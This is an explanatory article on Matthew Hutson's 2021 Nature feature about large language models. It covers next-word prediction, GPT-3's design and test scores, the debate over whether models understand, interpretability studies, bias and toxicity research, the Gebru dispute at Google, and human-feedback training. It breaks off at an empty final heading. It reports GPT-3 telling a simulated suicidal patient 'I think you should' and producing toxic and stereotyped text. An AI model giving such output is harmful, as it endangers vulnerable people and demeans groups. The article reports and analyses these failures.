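# Matthew Hutson's 2021 Nature feature on language-generating AI

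## The feature and the technology it described

In March 2021 the journal Nature published "Robo-writers: the rise and risks of language-generating AI" (volume 591, starting on page 22), a feature article by the science writer Matthew Hutson. Nature Podcast's *Audio long-read* (2021), a reading of the article that lasts just under 24 minutes, followed on April 6. The article is about large language models, which are neural networks that train on very large amounts of text to predict words and can then generate text. The best known at the time was GPT-3, which the company OpenAI had described in May 2020.

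Hutson is a freelance writer in New York and the author of *The 7 Laws of Magical Thinking*. According to a short biography at proto.life, Hutson writes mainly about psychology and artificial intelligence, for publications including The New Yorker, Science and Scientific American. WhoWhatWhy, which interviewed Hutson about a New Yorker article on runaway AI, also mentions a background in cognitive neuroscience.

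*Robo-writers* (Nature, 2021) says in its standfirst, the summary under the title, that a remarkable AI can write like humans but with "no understanding of what it's ...". The notes to Nature Podcast's *Audio long-read* add that companies around the world were already using large language models to improve search results, answer questions and propose computer code. According to the notes, the models can generate toxic or dangerous output because they train on statistical relationships between words and phrases. Researchers were trying to prevent this by addressing biases in the training data or by instilling common sense and moral judgement in the models. This account is based on those two published summaries.

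It is not obvious why statistics about words should lead to anything dangerous. The connection lies in what the training rewards.

### Predicting words and writing them

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. That is how Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook of the field, define it. In practice the unit is the token, which is a word or a piece of a word, but "word" will do for most purposes. The probability of a whole text is then a product of single predictions, as *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) sets out:

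P(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it.

Training starts with a network whose parameters, its adjustable numbers, are more or less random, so its early predictions are poor. A program feeds it real text, and at each position the network produces probabilities for the next word. The text already contains the right answer, so nobody has to label it. The error at each position, called the loss, is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the word that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if p was 0.5, and 4.6 if p was 0.01. The program averages the loss over many positions, adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the average, and moves on to more text.

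Jurafsky and Martin explain that after each prediction during training, the program discards the network's guess and supplies the true word before the network predicts the next one. The network is therefore trained only to continue text from the training data, but when it generates text it has to continue its own output.

The loss does not depend on whether a sentence is true or decent. If people often write a certain insult after a certain phrase, a network lowers its loss by predicting the insult, just as it would by predicting a correct date.

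A user gives the model a prompt, which is text for it to continue or answer. The model computes probabilities for the next word. The program then picks a word, adds it to the end of the prompt and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the program picks an end marker or reaches a length limit.

If the program always picks the most likely next word, the text is dull and repetitive. Picking at random according to the probabilities gives livelier text, but there are so many unlikely words that the program picks one of them too often, and the sentences turn strange. A common compromise is to use a setting called temperature. The network gives each word a score, and the program divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. A temperature below 1 makes likely words even more likely.

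### "The nurse said that"

In a simplified example with invented numbers, the phrase "The nurse said that" occurs 1,000 times in the training text and is followed by "she" 600 times, "he" 150 times, "the" 150 times and "they" 100 times.

The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match these proportions. A model that gives "she" 0.60 and "he" 0.15 has an average loss of about 1.11 on this phrase. A model that splits the same total equally, 0.375 each, has an average loss of about 1.25. Training therefore pushes the parameters towards the skew in the text.

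| Next word | Times in the training text | Probability after training | Probability at temperature 0.5 | Always taking the likeliest word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| she | 600 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 1 |
| he | 150 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |
| the | 150 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |
| they | 100 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 |

In the training text, "she" is four times as common as "he". Drawing words at random according to their learned probabilities keeps that ratio. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results, so the ratio becomes sixteen to one, and a program that always takes the most likely word never writes "he". The output can therefore be more skewed than the training text, even though the model has learned the proportions perfectly. Each chosen word also becomes part of the context for every later word, so once the program writes "she", the rest of the story will probably be about a woman.

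A real model's probabilities draw on all the training text similar to a prompt, not on a tally for each phrase, and most prompts never occur word for word in that text. This makes skews in real models harder to pin down than in the example. Alnegheimish, Guo and Sun (2022), in *Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models*, ran the experiment on GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. They put hundreds of occupations into the template "The … said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she". On average across the occupations, "he" was about 2.6 times as likely.

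Their other results also show the skew, but they suggest that a single template is a poor way to measure it, which makes that figure hard to take at face value. With "drove because" in place of "said that" the ratio rose to 4.0, and with "cried because" it fell to 1.5. When they replaced the occupation with the word "person", the average difference between the two probabilities in the largest model they compared fell only from 0.175 to 0.131. So a good part of what the template measured was a general lean towards "he", whatever the job. With longer prompts made from real Wikipedia sentences, the same model showed a difference of only 0.038.

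For nurses, the invented example leans the same way as OpenAI's findings on GPT-3. In the paper that introduced the model, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave it openings of the form "The detective was a" and compared the probabilities of male and female words. Nurse was among the occupations that leaned female, along with midwife, receptionist and housekeeper.

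### What GPT-3 was

GPT-3 is a transformer, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main parts. The first, called attention, computes how much weight to give to the tokens before each token and mixes in information from them according to those weights. In "The nurse said that", the final token, "that", can draw directly on "nurse". The second part then transforms each token's list separately. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's list into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

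In GPT-3 the stack has 96 layers, and each token's list has 12,288 numbers. Those two figures are nearly enough to calculate the model's size. The attention part of a layer consists mainly of four grids of 12,288 by 12,288 parameters, and the other part has as many parameters as eight more such grids. Twelve grids in each of 96 layers make about 174 billion parameters. The published total is 175 billion, and the table that turns tokens into lists accounts for most of the difference. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and the largest comparable model before GPT-3 had 17 billion.

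Brown and colleagues describe their approach to GPT-3 as a fairly direct scaling-up of GPT-2, with a larger network, more varied data and longer training. They hypothesized that skill at many tasks would keep improving with size, as the loss had in earlier work, and trained eight models, from 125 million parameters upwards, to test this.

The podcast notes mention "billions of words from books, articles and websites". OpenAI's paper gives the mixture:

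| Source | Share of training | Passes through the data | Tokens available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, filtered | 60% | 0.44 | 410 billion |
| WebText2, web pages collected by scraping links | 22% | 2.9 | 19 billion |
| Books1, a collection of books from the internet | 8% | 1.9 | 12 billion |
| Books2, a second such collection | 8% | 0.43 | 55 billion |
| English Wikipedia | 3% | 3.4 | 3 billion |

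OpenAI's researchers trained the model on 300 billion tokens in total, using less than half of the filtered Common Crawl but going through Wikipedia more than three times. They had cut 45 terabytes of compressed Common Crawl text to 570 gigabytes by keeping pages that resembled collections they considered high in quality and removing near-duplicates. They then deliberately sampled their most trusted sources more often than the size of those sources would warrant. WebText2 made up under 4 percent of the available tokens but supplied 22 percent of the training examples.

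A model learns the proportions in the mixture of data its builders chose, so they could try to make it safer by choosing a different mixture. But GPT-3's filter selected text that resembled good writing, and well-written text can be as skewed about nurses as any other text.

### Prompts in place of training

GPT-3 received attention both for its size and for how people could use it. Before GPT-3, people usually adapted a language model to a particular task by fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of that task with correct answers, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of them. Brown and colleagues instead used what they call few-shot learning. The user writes a few worked examples into the prompt, such as English sentences each followed by a French translation, and ends with an untranslated English sentence. The most likely continuation is a French sentence. The model's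 parameters don't change, so it retains nothing from the examples once the prompt is gone.

The prompt and the continuation had to fit into 2,048 tokens, which left room for 10 to 100 examples in most tasks. The paper also tested prompts with one example and prompts with only an instruction.

It is unclear whether "learning" is the right word. Brown and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training, and they suspect this varies by task. Jurafsky and Martin cite later experiments in which examples with wrong answers still improved results. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from showing the model the kind of task and the form the answer should take.

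GPT-3 had a large practical effect for businesses because developers could build products on it by writing prompts in English. OpenAI opened access on request in June 2020. *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (OpenAI, 2021) reports that by March 25, 2021 more than 300 applications were using the model and together generated an average of 4.5 billion words a day. The search company Algolia used it to find answers in news archives, and Viable used it to summarise customer feedback. The usage figures come from a company announcement meant to attract developers, but they fit the podcast notes' point that commercial use was well under way. OpenAI also reviewed every application before launch and had built a filter that classed text as safe, sensitive or unsafe, so it plainly did not consider the raw output fit for every use.

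### Before ChatGPT

The feature came out ten months after OpenAI's paper and 20 months before the company released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Unlike ChatGPT, the GPT-3 of the 2020 paper had been trained only to predict text. Given a question, it might answer, or it might continue with more questions, since lists of questions are also common on the web.

Jurafsky and Martin describe two more stages that today's models go through. In instruction tuning, the model trains on requests paired with suitable responses. Human feedback training then adjusts the model towards the answers that people rate as better. Brown and colleagues had already expected that scaling up pure prediction would run into limits, partly because it treats every token as equally important. They named learning the training goal from humans as a promising addition.

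The first stage has changed much less. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* says that large models in 2026 are still typically transformers trained to predict the next token, and that the choices involved have stayed "remarkably consistent". GPT-3 itself is no longer available. OpenAI scheduled the shutdown of the original versions, including the largest, for January 4, 2024, according to *PSA*, a notice on its developer forum.

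Hutson continued to write about the technology for Nature. Hutson's *Could AI help you to write your next paper?* (2022) appeared in November, the month of ChatGPT's release. *How does ChatGPT 'think'?* (2024), reproduced in Scientific American as *How Does ChatGPT Think?*, covered researchers' attempts to work out what happens inside these models. By then, the flat statement in the 2021 standfirst was disputed. The 2024 article reports the view that language models combine patterns of text without understanding the substance, then immediately gives the view that more is going on, including reasoning.

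## Whether fluent writing shows understanding

The feature's standfirst contains two claims, that the AI can write like humans and that it does not understand what it writes. Tests can settle a good deal about what a model can do, but whether it understands also depends on what "understand" means, and people can disagree about that even if they agree about every test score. OpenAI's researchers wrote mostly about ability. Their best-known critics started from the nature of meaning but also drew conclusions about ability, and those conclusions are the easiest part of the dispute to check against later evidence.

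### One model, many tests

The case for GPT-3 rested on the range of tasks a single model could do. Brown and colleagues tested it on more than two dozen sets of questions, using few-shot prompts, and compared its scores with those of fine-tuned systems.

| Test | Task | GPT-3, few-shot | Best fine-tuned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| Natural Questions | Detailed factual questions | 29.9 | 44.5 |
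| CoQA | Conversation about a passage | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| QuAC | A student's questions to a teacher about a passage | 44.3 | 74.4 |
| DROP | Questions that need arithmetic on a passage | 36.5 | 89.1 |
| RACE-h | High-school English exams, multiple choice | 46.8 | 90.0 |
| WiC | Does a word mean the same in two sentences? | 49.4 | 76.1 |

For CoQA, QuAC and DROP, the numbers are F1 scores out of 100, which measure how much the words of an answer overlap with those of a reference answer. The other numbers are percentages of correct answers.

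The trivia score is the most striking, because the system that GPT-3 beat could search an index of 21 million documents, while GPT-3 had only its parameters. Its reading comprehension was erratic, coming within three points of the human baseline on CoQA but scoring 13 points below an early neural system on QuAC. On WiC it did no better than chance, and rewording the task didn't help much. Brown and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may be at a disadvantage when it has to look back and compare two pieces of text, because it reads only from left to right, so the WiC score may not reflect a failure to grasp what words mean.

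Arithmetic is a more objective test, since a sum is right or wrong whoever reads it. The researchers generated 2,000 random problems of each type. GPT-3 got 100 percent of two-digit additions right, 80.2 percent of three-digit additions, about a quarter of four-digit problems and a tenth of five-digit ones. The next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved two-digit problems only half the time. To see whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers, the researchers searched the training data for the three-digit problems and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. Many wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1. It seems much more likely that GPT-3 had partly learned a procedure than that it had memorised the answers.

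The other tests needed a similar check, because test questions often end up on the web, where most of the training data came from. The researchers had tried to remove the overlaps before training, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. They instead made a clean version of each test by dropping, roughly, every question that shared a run of 13 words with the training data. This flagged more than half of the questions in a quarter of the tests, but most scores hardly changed. One exception was PIQA, a test of physical common sense on which GPT-3 had set a record, where the score fell by 3 points. The training data also contained 132 of the 273 puzzles in the Winograd test, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, but that score fell by only 2.6 percent.

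This was a reasonable way to find copied questions, but it would miss paraphrased ones. The researchers also concede that the clean questions might happen to be easier, which would hide an effect of memorisation. Outside the formal tests, they noticed that GPT-3 had trouble with questions such as whether cheese would melt in a fridge.

They were cautious about interpreting the scores. They wrote that models like GPT-3 have no grounding in video or physical interaction and so lack a lot of context about the world.

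### The argument from form and meaning

The critics began from the same gap and went much further. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), argue that a system with access only to the form of language cannot learn meaning, even in principle. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller works at Saarland University. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate, their paper grew out of a long argument on Twitter in 2018.

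They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define a language model as any system trained only to predict strings of text, so it is trained only on form.

Meaning connects form to something outside language. Bender and Koller write it as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, the purpose a person uses the expression for. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. If someone says "Open the window!", the intent concerns an actual window, but intents can also concern abstract things, such as a bank account or an imagined world.

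A model might still learn meaning if form carries enough clues to reconstruct the relation. Bender and Koller need the further premise that it does not, and they support it with a thought experiment. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics, and in time it can predict how one speaker will reply to the other. Then it cuts the cable and takes that speaker's place.

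The octopus handles small talk well. When the other islander describes a new coconut catapult, it answers "Cool idea, great job!", because that reply used to follow similar messages. Then a bear attacks, and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has no idea what sticks or bears are, and Bender and Koller conclude that it would have nothing useful to offer. When they gave the islander's plea to GPT-2, one of its suggestions was to punch the bear and run to the store.

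Bender and Koller argue that giving the octopus more text would make no difference, because people always have new things to say and it would have to memorise infinitely many responses. Bender (2023) offers a version with abundant text in *ChatGPT in a Medical Setting*, a lecture at a Toronto hospital. You sit in the National Library of Thailand for as long as you like, but someone has removed every picture and every word that isn't Thai. Bender thinks you could learn the language only by using outside information, for instance by recognising a translation of a book you already know.

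In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, published the same month as the Nature feature, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) point out that people automatically make sense of language by imagining what its author believes and intends, even when there is no author. The coherence of generated text may therefore come from the reader. They describe a language model as a "stochastic parrot", a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" by probability and without reference to meaning.

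There was also evidence that good scores can mislead. Researchers had found that BERT, an earlier Google model, did well on a test of reasoning about arguments by relying on words that hinted at the answer. When they added negated versions of the questions, those words no longer indicated the answer, and BERT's score fell to chance.

The point about readers seems right, but it shows at most that fluency isn't evidence for or against understanding. To conclude that language models don't understand, critics need the premise that form carries too little information, and most of the replies dispute that premise.

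### Where the replies aim

Bender and Koller made one prediction that failed almost at once. When they asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals", it gave seven, six, ten and five, and one continuation with no number. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM". GPT-3 fits their definition of a pure language model exactly, and OpenAI had published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020, two months before theirs came out. A comment on the essay *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* cites this prediction as a favourite example of sceptics being proved wrong.

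The failure matters beyond the sum itself because Bender and Koller assumed that a learner without access to meaning would have to memorise its responses. GPT-3's arithmetic shows another possibility, that a model can extract a procedure from form and apply it to cases that were not in its training data.

*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* argues that "stitching" describes a Markov chain, a simple model that records how often one word follows another, but not a transformer, which has rich internal representations. This slightly overstates the difference, because a transformer with a fixed window is technically also a Markov chain, one whose state is the whole window. But nobody could build such a chain by counting, because almost every long passage is new, so the network must have learned something more general than which words followed which.

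Others deny that models get only form. According to *Polly wants a better argument*, many current models meet the critics' criteria for grounding, and the critics' argument fails even for models trained only on text.

One can also reject Bender and Koller's definition of meaning. Their discussion of translation shows what it implies. They considered a system that learned from separate texts in two languages and came to translate as well as systems trained on paired translations. They admitted that this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but said they would infer that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. GPT-3 came close to being such a system. Translating from German into English, it scored 40.6 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against 40.2 for the best conventionally trained system that Brown and colleagues could find, though they doubted that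 40.2 was the true record. However, GPT-3's prompts included 64 paired sentences, and it did far worse from English into Romanian.

Bender and Koller's answer is consistent, but if success at any task can show that the task didn't need understanding, then no test score can count against the claim that models don't understand.

### Looking inside

Scores measure only a model's output. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) looked at what happens inside a model. They trained a small transformer to predict moves in Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. The training data contained only lists of moves, with no rules or description of the board, yet nearly all the moves the model predicted were legal.

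The researchers then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict from the network's internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white. The probes were wrong about 1.7 percent of the time, compared with about 26 percent for probes trained on an untrained network. When the researchers altered the activity to encode a different board, the model's predictions changed to moves that were legal on that board, even if no real game could produce it. So the model was using the board state, which it had inferred from form alone.

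This is the best evidence against the premise that form carries too little information. It also counts against the statement in *Stochastic Parrots* that generated text isn't grounded in "any model of the world". Bender and Koller had said that the internal representations of neural networks lack interpretations, meaning something like a way to test them for truth. The Othello model's board can be tested for truth by comparing it with the position in the game. But Othello is an unusually favorable case, because the moves determine the board completely, whereas sentences leave most of the world unspecified, and because players don't use moves to tell each other anything.

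In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more readable copy of the network from 30 million "features", many of which correspond to a concept a person can name, and traced how the features affect one another. They then tested the resulting hypotheses on the original model.

When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers Austin. The tracing showed that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered Sacramento. A model that had only memorised the sentence would not respond that way, although the researchers also found a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step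 route.

They also had the model complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". Features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit", became active at the line break, before the model began the second line, and influenced how that line ended. A model that produces one word at a time can evidently prepare more than one word ahead. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), adds that the model uses some of the same features for the same concept in different languages, and that it shares more features across languages than a smaller model does.

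The researchers chose these examples from their successes. Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they found planned rhymes in about half of the poems. They also work for the company that sells the model, though the swap experiments change its actual answers, which leaves less to interpretation. The study can't settle whether a Texas feature is about Texas, as Bender and Koller would require, or only about the word's relations to other words. It also doesn't test their claim about training on prediction alone, because Claude's training included more than that.

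### Proofs, and training beyond prediction

By late 2026, the question of what AI could do had moved far beyond sums like three plus five. In November, OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. The disproof passed the proof checker Lean, as Huiberts (November 2026) reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. Two months earlier, OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, that some 10,000 AI agents found in 88 hours. The Hirsch result is the simpler example because a mathematician disputes the credit for the Navier–Stokes solution, as Live Science (September 2026) reports in *Why would you ruin your career?*.

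A proof checked in Lean answers the worry that generous readers find sense in fluent text, because Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. But Lean itself works on form, so a critic can accept the proofs and say that mathematics allows more to be done with form than anyone expected. Tao and 24 other Fields medallists (September 2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, accept that AI can now solve major problems, but call this only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. They seem to mean the understanding that people gain from mathematics, not a model's understanding.

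The proofs don't refute Bender and Koller's claim about pure language models either, because today's leading systems are not pure language models. They learn from human ratings, many take in images, and developers train them on mathematics and programming tasks whose results a program checks. Bender and Koller wrote that a learner could conceivably acquire meaning from form plus some kind of grounding. One of their examples, a collection of dialogues with notes on which exchanges succeeded, is very similar to what human feedback training supplies. They also accepted that software tests, which pair a program's inputs with its outputs, give partial grounding in what code means. By their own criteria, their 2020 argument no longer shows that the leading models cannot learn meaning, though it doesn't follow that they have.

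Bender's position has not softened. In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) grants that current chatbots are more complex than ELIZA, a 1966 program that turned its users' statements into questions. But Bender argues that "at a fundamental level they are also only manipulating linguistic form", and that users imagine a mind behind the text, as ELIZA's users did. In response to claims that models reason, Bender suggests that the system is repeatedly producing likely next words and the people testing it interpret this as reasoning. Bender also argues that without a theory of how the system gets its results, success on a finite set of test questions can't support a claim about general capability.

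The demand for a theory is fair, and the work on Othello and Claude begins to answer it. The alternative explanation, that testers misinterpret the output, is harder to accept now because it can't account for a result that Lean accepts. Bender's article came out in June 2026, before the proofs. The critics' remaining objections are mostly about the writer's side of communication. Ratings may teach a model what a user wants, but they don't show that the model means anything by its reply. As a practical way to tell real communicative intent from mere steering of the output, Bender and colleagues suggested asking whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces, a question that no improvement in a model's abilities would answer.

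## Bias, toxic output and dangerous advice

A language model's output can do harm whether or not the model understands it. By March 2021, researchers had measured how GPT-3 described women, racial groups and religions, and how often it produced abusive text. A healthcare company had also published a test in which GPT-3 approved of a simulated patient's suicide.

### OpenAI's own probes

Nurse was one of the exceptions when OpenAI's researchers compared male and female words after openings such as "The detective was a". For 83 percent of the 388 occupations they tried, GPT-3 gave male words the higher probability. To measure the size of the lean, they averaged this quantity over all the occupations:

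log( P(female word | opening) / P(male word | opening) )

An average of zero would mean no overall lean toward male or female words. The average was −1.11, which with natural logarithms means male words were typically about three times as likely. When the opening became "The competent detective was a", the average fell to −2.14, or about eight and a half times as likely. With "incompetent" instead, it was −1.15, almost the same as with neither word. So describing someone as good at a job strengthened the model's lean toward male words.

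The researchers also had GPT-3 write 800 continuations of each of several openings, such as "She was very", and counted the descriptive words. "Beautiful" appeared 158 times with female pronouns, while the words for men were much less often about appearance. For race, they scored the words near each racial label from −100 (very negative) to 100 (very positive). "Black" had the lowest score in five of the seven models they compared, and "Asian" the highest in three. "Violent", "terrorism" and "terrorist" appeared near Islam more often than near other religions.

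The race scores are the weakest evidence among these results. The openings prompted the model to describe people by race, so the scores don't show how it writes when the prompt doesn't mention race. The method also only counts words, so a passage condemning slavery would lower the score for "Black". The gender result compares probabilities directly, though its exact size depends on the template.

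GPT-3, the largest of OpenAI's models, was also the most accurate on Winogender, a test of whom a pronoun refers to, at 64 percent, so greater size did not make every problem worse.

### Abuse from harmless openings

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) measured how easily language models produce toxic output. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, split each in half, and had each model continue every first half 25 times. An automated scorer, Perspective API, then estimated the probability that a reader would find each text rude or disrespectful. The researchers counted a text as toxic if it scored at least 0.5.

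GPT-3 wrote at least one toxic continuation 87 percent of the time when the opening was itself toxic, and still did so 50 percent of the time when the opening was harmless by the same measure.

That second number is the chance of at least one bad result in 25 tries. If every harmless opening carried the same risk, about 2.7 percent of individual continuations would be bad. If the risk varied, the share would be higher. The openings also weren't typical. The researchers deliberately chose sentences so that half were toxic as a whole, and the toxicity was usually in only the first or second half of a sentence. More than a third of the harmless openings therefore came from sentences that the original writer had finished in a toxic way.

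Even so, a few percent is a lot for a commercial service, and the study shows that a company can't prevent toxic output just by checking what users type. The training text is a likely source. The same scorer rated 4.3 percent of the documents in GPT-2's training data as toxic, and GPT-3 was trained on an expanded version of that collection.

### The medical chatbot

Nabla, a healthcare technology company in Paris, tested GPT-3 on tasks from appointment booking to diagnosis. In *Doctor GPT-3*, Riera, Rousseau and Baudelaire report that the model offered a 7pm appointment to a patient who had asked for 6pm. It could find the price of an X-ray in a table of benefits but couldn't add up the prices of several examinations. It also missed a pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung.

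In the mental health test, a simulated patient asked about suicide. The model replied, "I think you should", according to IndiaAI's *This bot actually suggests patients to kill themselves* (2020).

No patient was involved, and one exchange can't show how often this would happen. The same team found that at a temperature of 0.9, which leaves a good deal to chance, GPT-3 could give opposite answers to the same input. OpenAI's guidelines also classed diagnosis as an unsupported use. Still, one exchange was enough to show that nobody could be certain GPT-3's replies would be harmless. Riera and colleagues compared it with the rule-based ELIZA, whose makers could be certain because they controlled every possible reply.

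### Why more data was not the answer

Bender and colleagues argue in *Stochastic Parrots* that training a model on a huge part of the web won't make it reflect everyone's views or dilute the extremes, because each step in collecting the data favours people who are already well represented.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" describes how some groups become underrepresented at each stage between writing text and training a model on it. Young people and people in rich countries are more likely to be online. GPT-2's data came from pages linked on Reddit, where 67 percent of American users were men and 64 percent were between 18 and 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's contributors found that only 8.8 to 15 percent were women or girls. Harassment drives some people off the big sites, and the smaller sites they move to have fewer incoming links, so a crawler is less likely to find them. Filters then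 remove more text, and nobody had measured what GPT-3's filter removed besides unintelligible pages.

The paper adds that a fixed dataset preserves old attitudes while movements such as Black Lives Matter change how people write. Retraining a model often enough to keep up with these changes is too expensive.

Finally, Bender and colleagues argue that testers can find only the biases they think to look for, and that the usual categories come from American law. Examining the training data would be better, but a large enough collection is impossible to document after the fact. They call this problem "documentation debt" and propose that builders collect only as much text as they have the budget to document.

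The surveys are good evidence for the claim about who writes the text. They don't establish the stronger claim that white supremacist and misogynistic views are more common in the data than in the population, which the paper infers without measuring. The claim about documentation also seems a little too strong. A month after the paper came out, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) partially audited C4, a large public collection of web text, and found a good deal. But outsiders could audit C4 only because it was available to them, unlike GPT-3's training data.

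### The dispute at Google

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team when the paper was written but had left the company by the time it appeared. Google says Gebru resigned, but Gebru says she was fired.

Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints in full Gebru's email to an internal group for women and allies. According to the email, Gebru told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and sent a draft to more than 30 researchers. After two months with no feedback from those staff, a manager called a meeting at a few hours' notice and ordered Gebru to retract the paper. Gebru could hear the objections only when a manager read them aloud from a confidential document, and wasn't told who had made them. Gebru wrote a detailed answer, and says management ignored it.

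Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, gave the company's account in an email that Platformer also prints. He wrote that the team shared the paper one day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks, and submitted it without waiting for the review. He said the reviewers then found that it left out recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. According to Dean, Gebru demanded the names of everyone consulted, among other conditions, and offered to leave if Google refused. Dean wrote that Google accepted "her decision to resign".

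Both sides agree that Gebru set conditions and that Google did not meet them. But in a tweet quoted by Information Age, Gebru denied having resigned and said the plan had been to discuss the matter after a vacation. Google cut off Gebru's email account before then.

Dean's criticism of the paper is easier to assess. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) found that the draft had 128 references and did mention work on efficiency and on measuring bias, though the draft argued that such work was not enough. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. More than 1,400 Google employees signed a protest letter. In February 2021 Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, said she had also been fired (Fortune, 2021).

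### Cleaning the training data

The simplest way to address biases in the training data, the first remedy in Nature's podcast notes, is to remove offensive text.

Gehman and colleagues tried several methods on GPT-2. The percentages are again the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25.

| Method | Harmless openings | Toxic openings |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 48% | 88% |
| Forbid a list of offensive words | 43% | 81% |
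| Train further on non-toxic text | 23% | 59% |

Better data clearly helped, and banning words hardly did, since people can be vicious without swearing.

The difficulty is what else a filter removes. The makers of C4 discarded every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* compared the collection with a version that had skipped this step:

| Estimated variety of English | Documents removed by the word list |
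|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

A statistical model trained on tweets assigned the varieties, so these are rough estimates, but the gap is too wide for errors in the estimates alone to explain. Documents that mentioned sexual orientation were also especially likely to be removed. In a small sample of removed pages that mentioned the word "gay", 36 percent were neither offensive nor sexual, and some were about marriage.

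Replacing the word list with a trained classifier doesn't solve this. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) explains that the labelled examples used to train such classifiers tend to link African American English, and mentions of minority identities, with toxicity. A model steered by the classifier learns to avoid both and becomes worse at continuing text in African American English. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues found a similar loss at DeepMind in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They also found that people often disagreed with the toxicity scorer about the outputs it still flagged after a model had been thoroughly detoxified. Past a certain point, then, a developer may be making a model worse at handling minority speech to improve a score that no longer matches human judgment well.

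This supports Dean's point that people were working on the problem, and also the paper's point that the work was not enough.

### Training on people's judgements

The podcast notes' second remedy is to instil common sense and moral judgement. The method that developers came to rely on, human feedback training, does something more modest, which is to teach a model what people approve of. It usually works like this:

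1. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model trains on them.
2. The model writes several answers to each of many new prompts, and people rank them.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts the rankings. The predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so a lead of 2 points means about 88 percent.
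4. The language model writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and a program adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from where it started.

Next-word training cannot penalise "I think you should" as an answer to a suicidal patient if that is a likely continuation. In training with a reward model, a human rater can rank that answer last, and the reward model can then give low scores to such answers on similar prompts that no rater has seen.

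OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that people preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. On Gehman's prompts, InstructGPT produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful. The advantage disappeared without that instruction, and InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3 when asked for toxic text. It did not do significantly better on Winogender or on a second test of bias.

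So the training mostly made the model better at doing what it was asked. That helps a great deal with abusive output that nobody wanted, but less with stereotypes that neither the user nor the rater notices.

### Chatbots in 2025 and 2026

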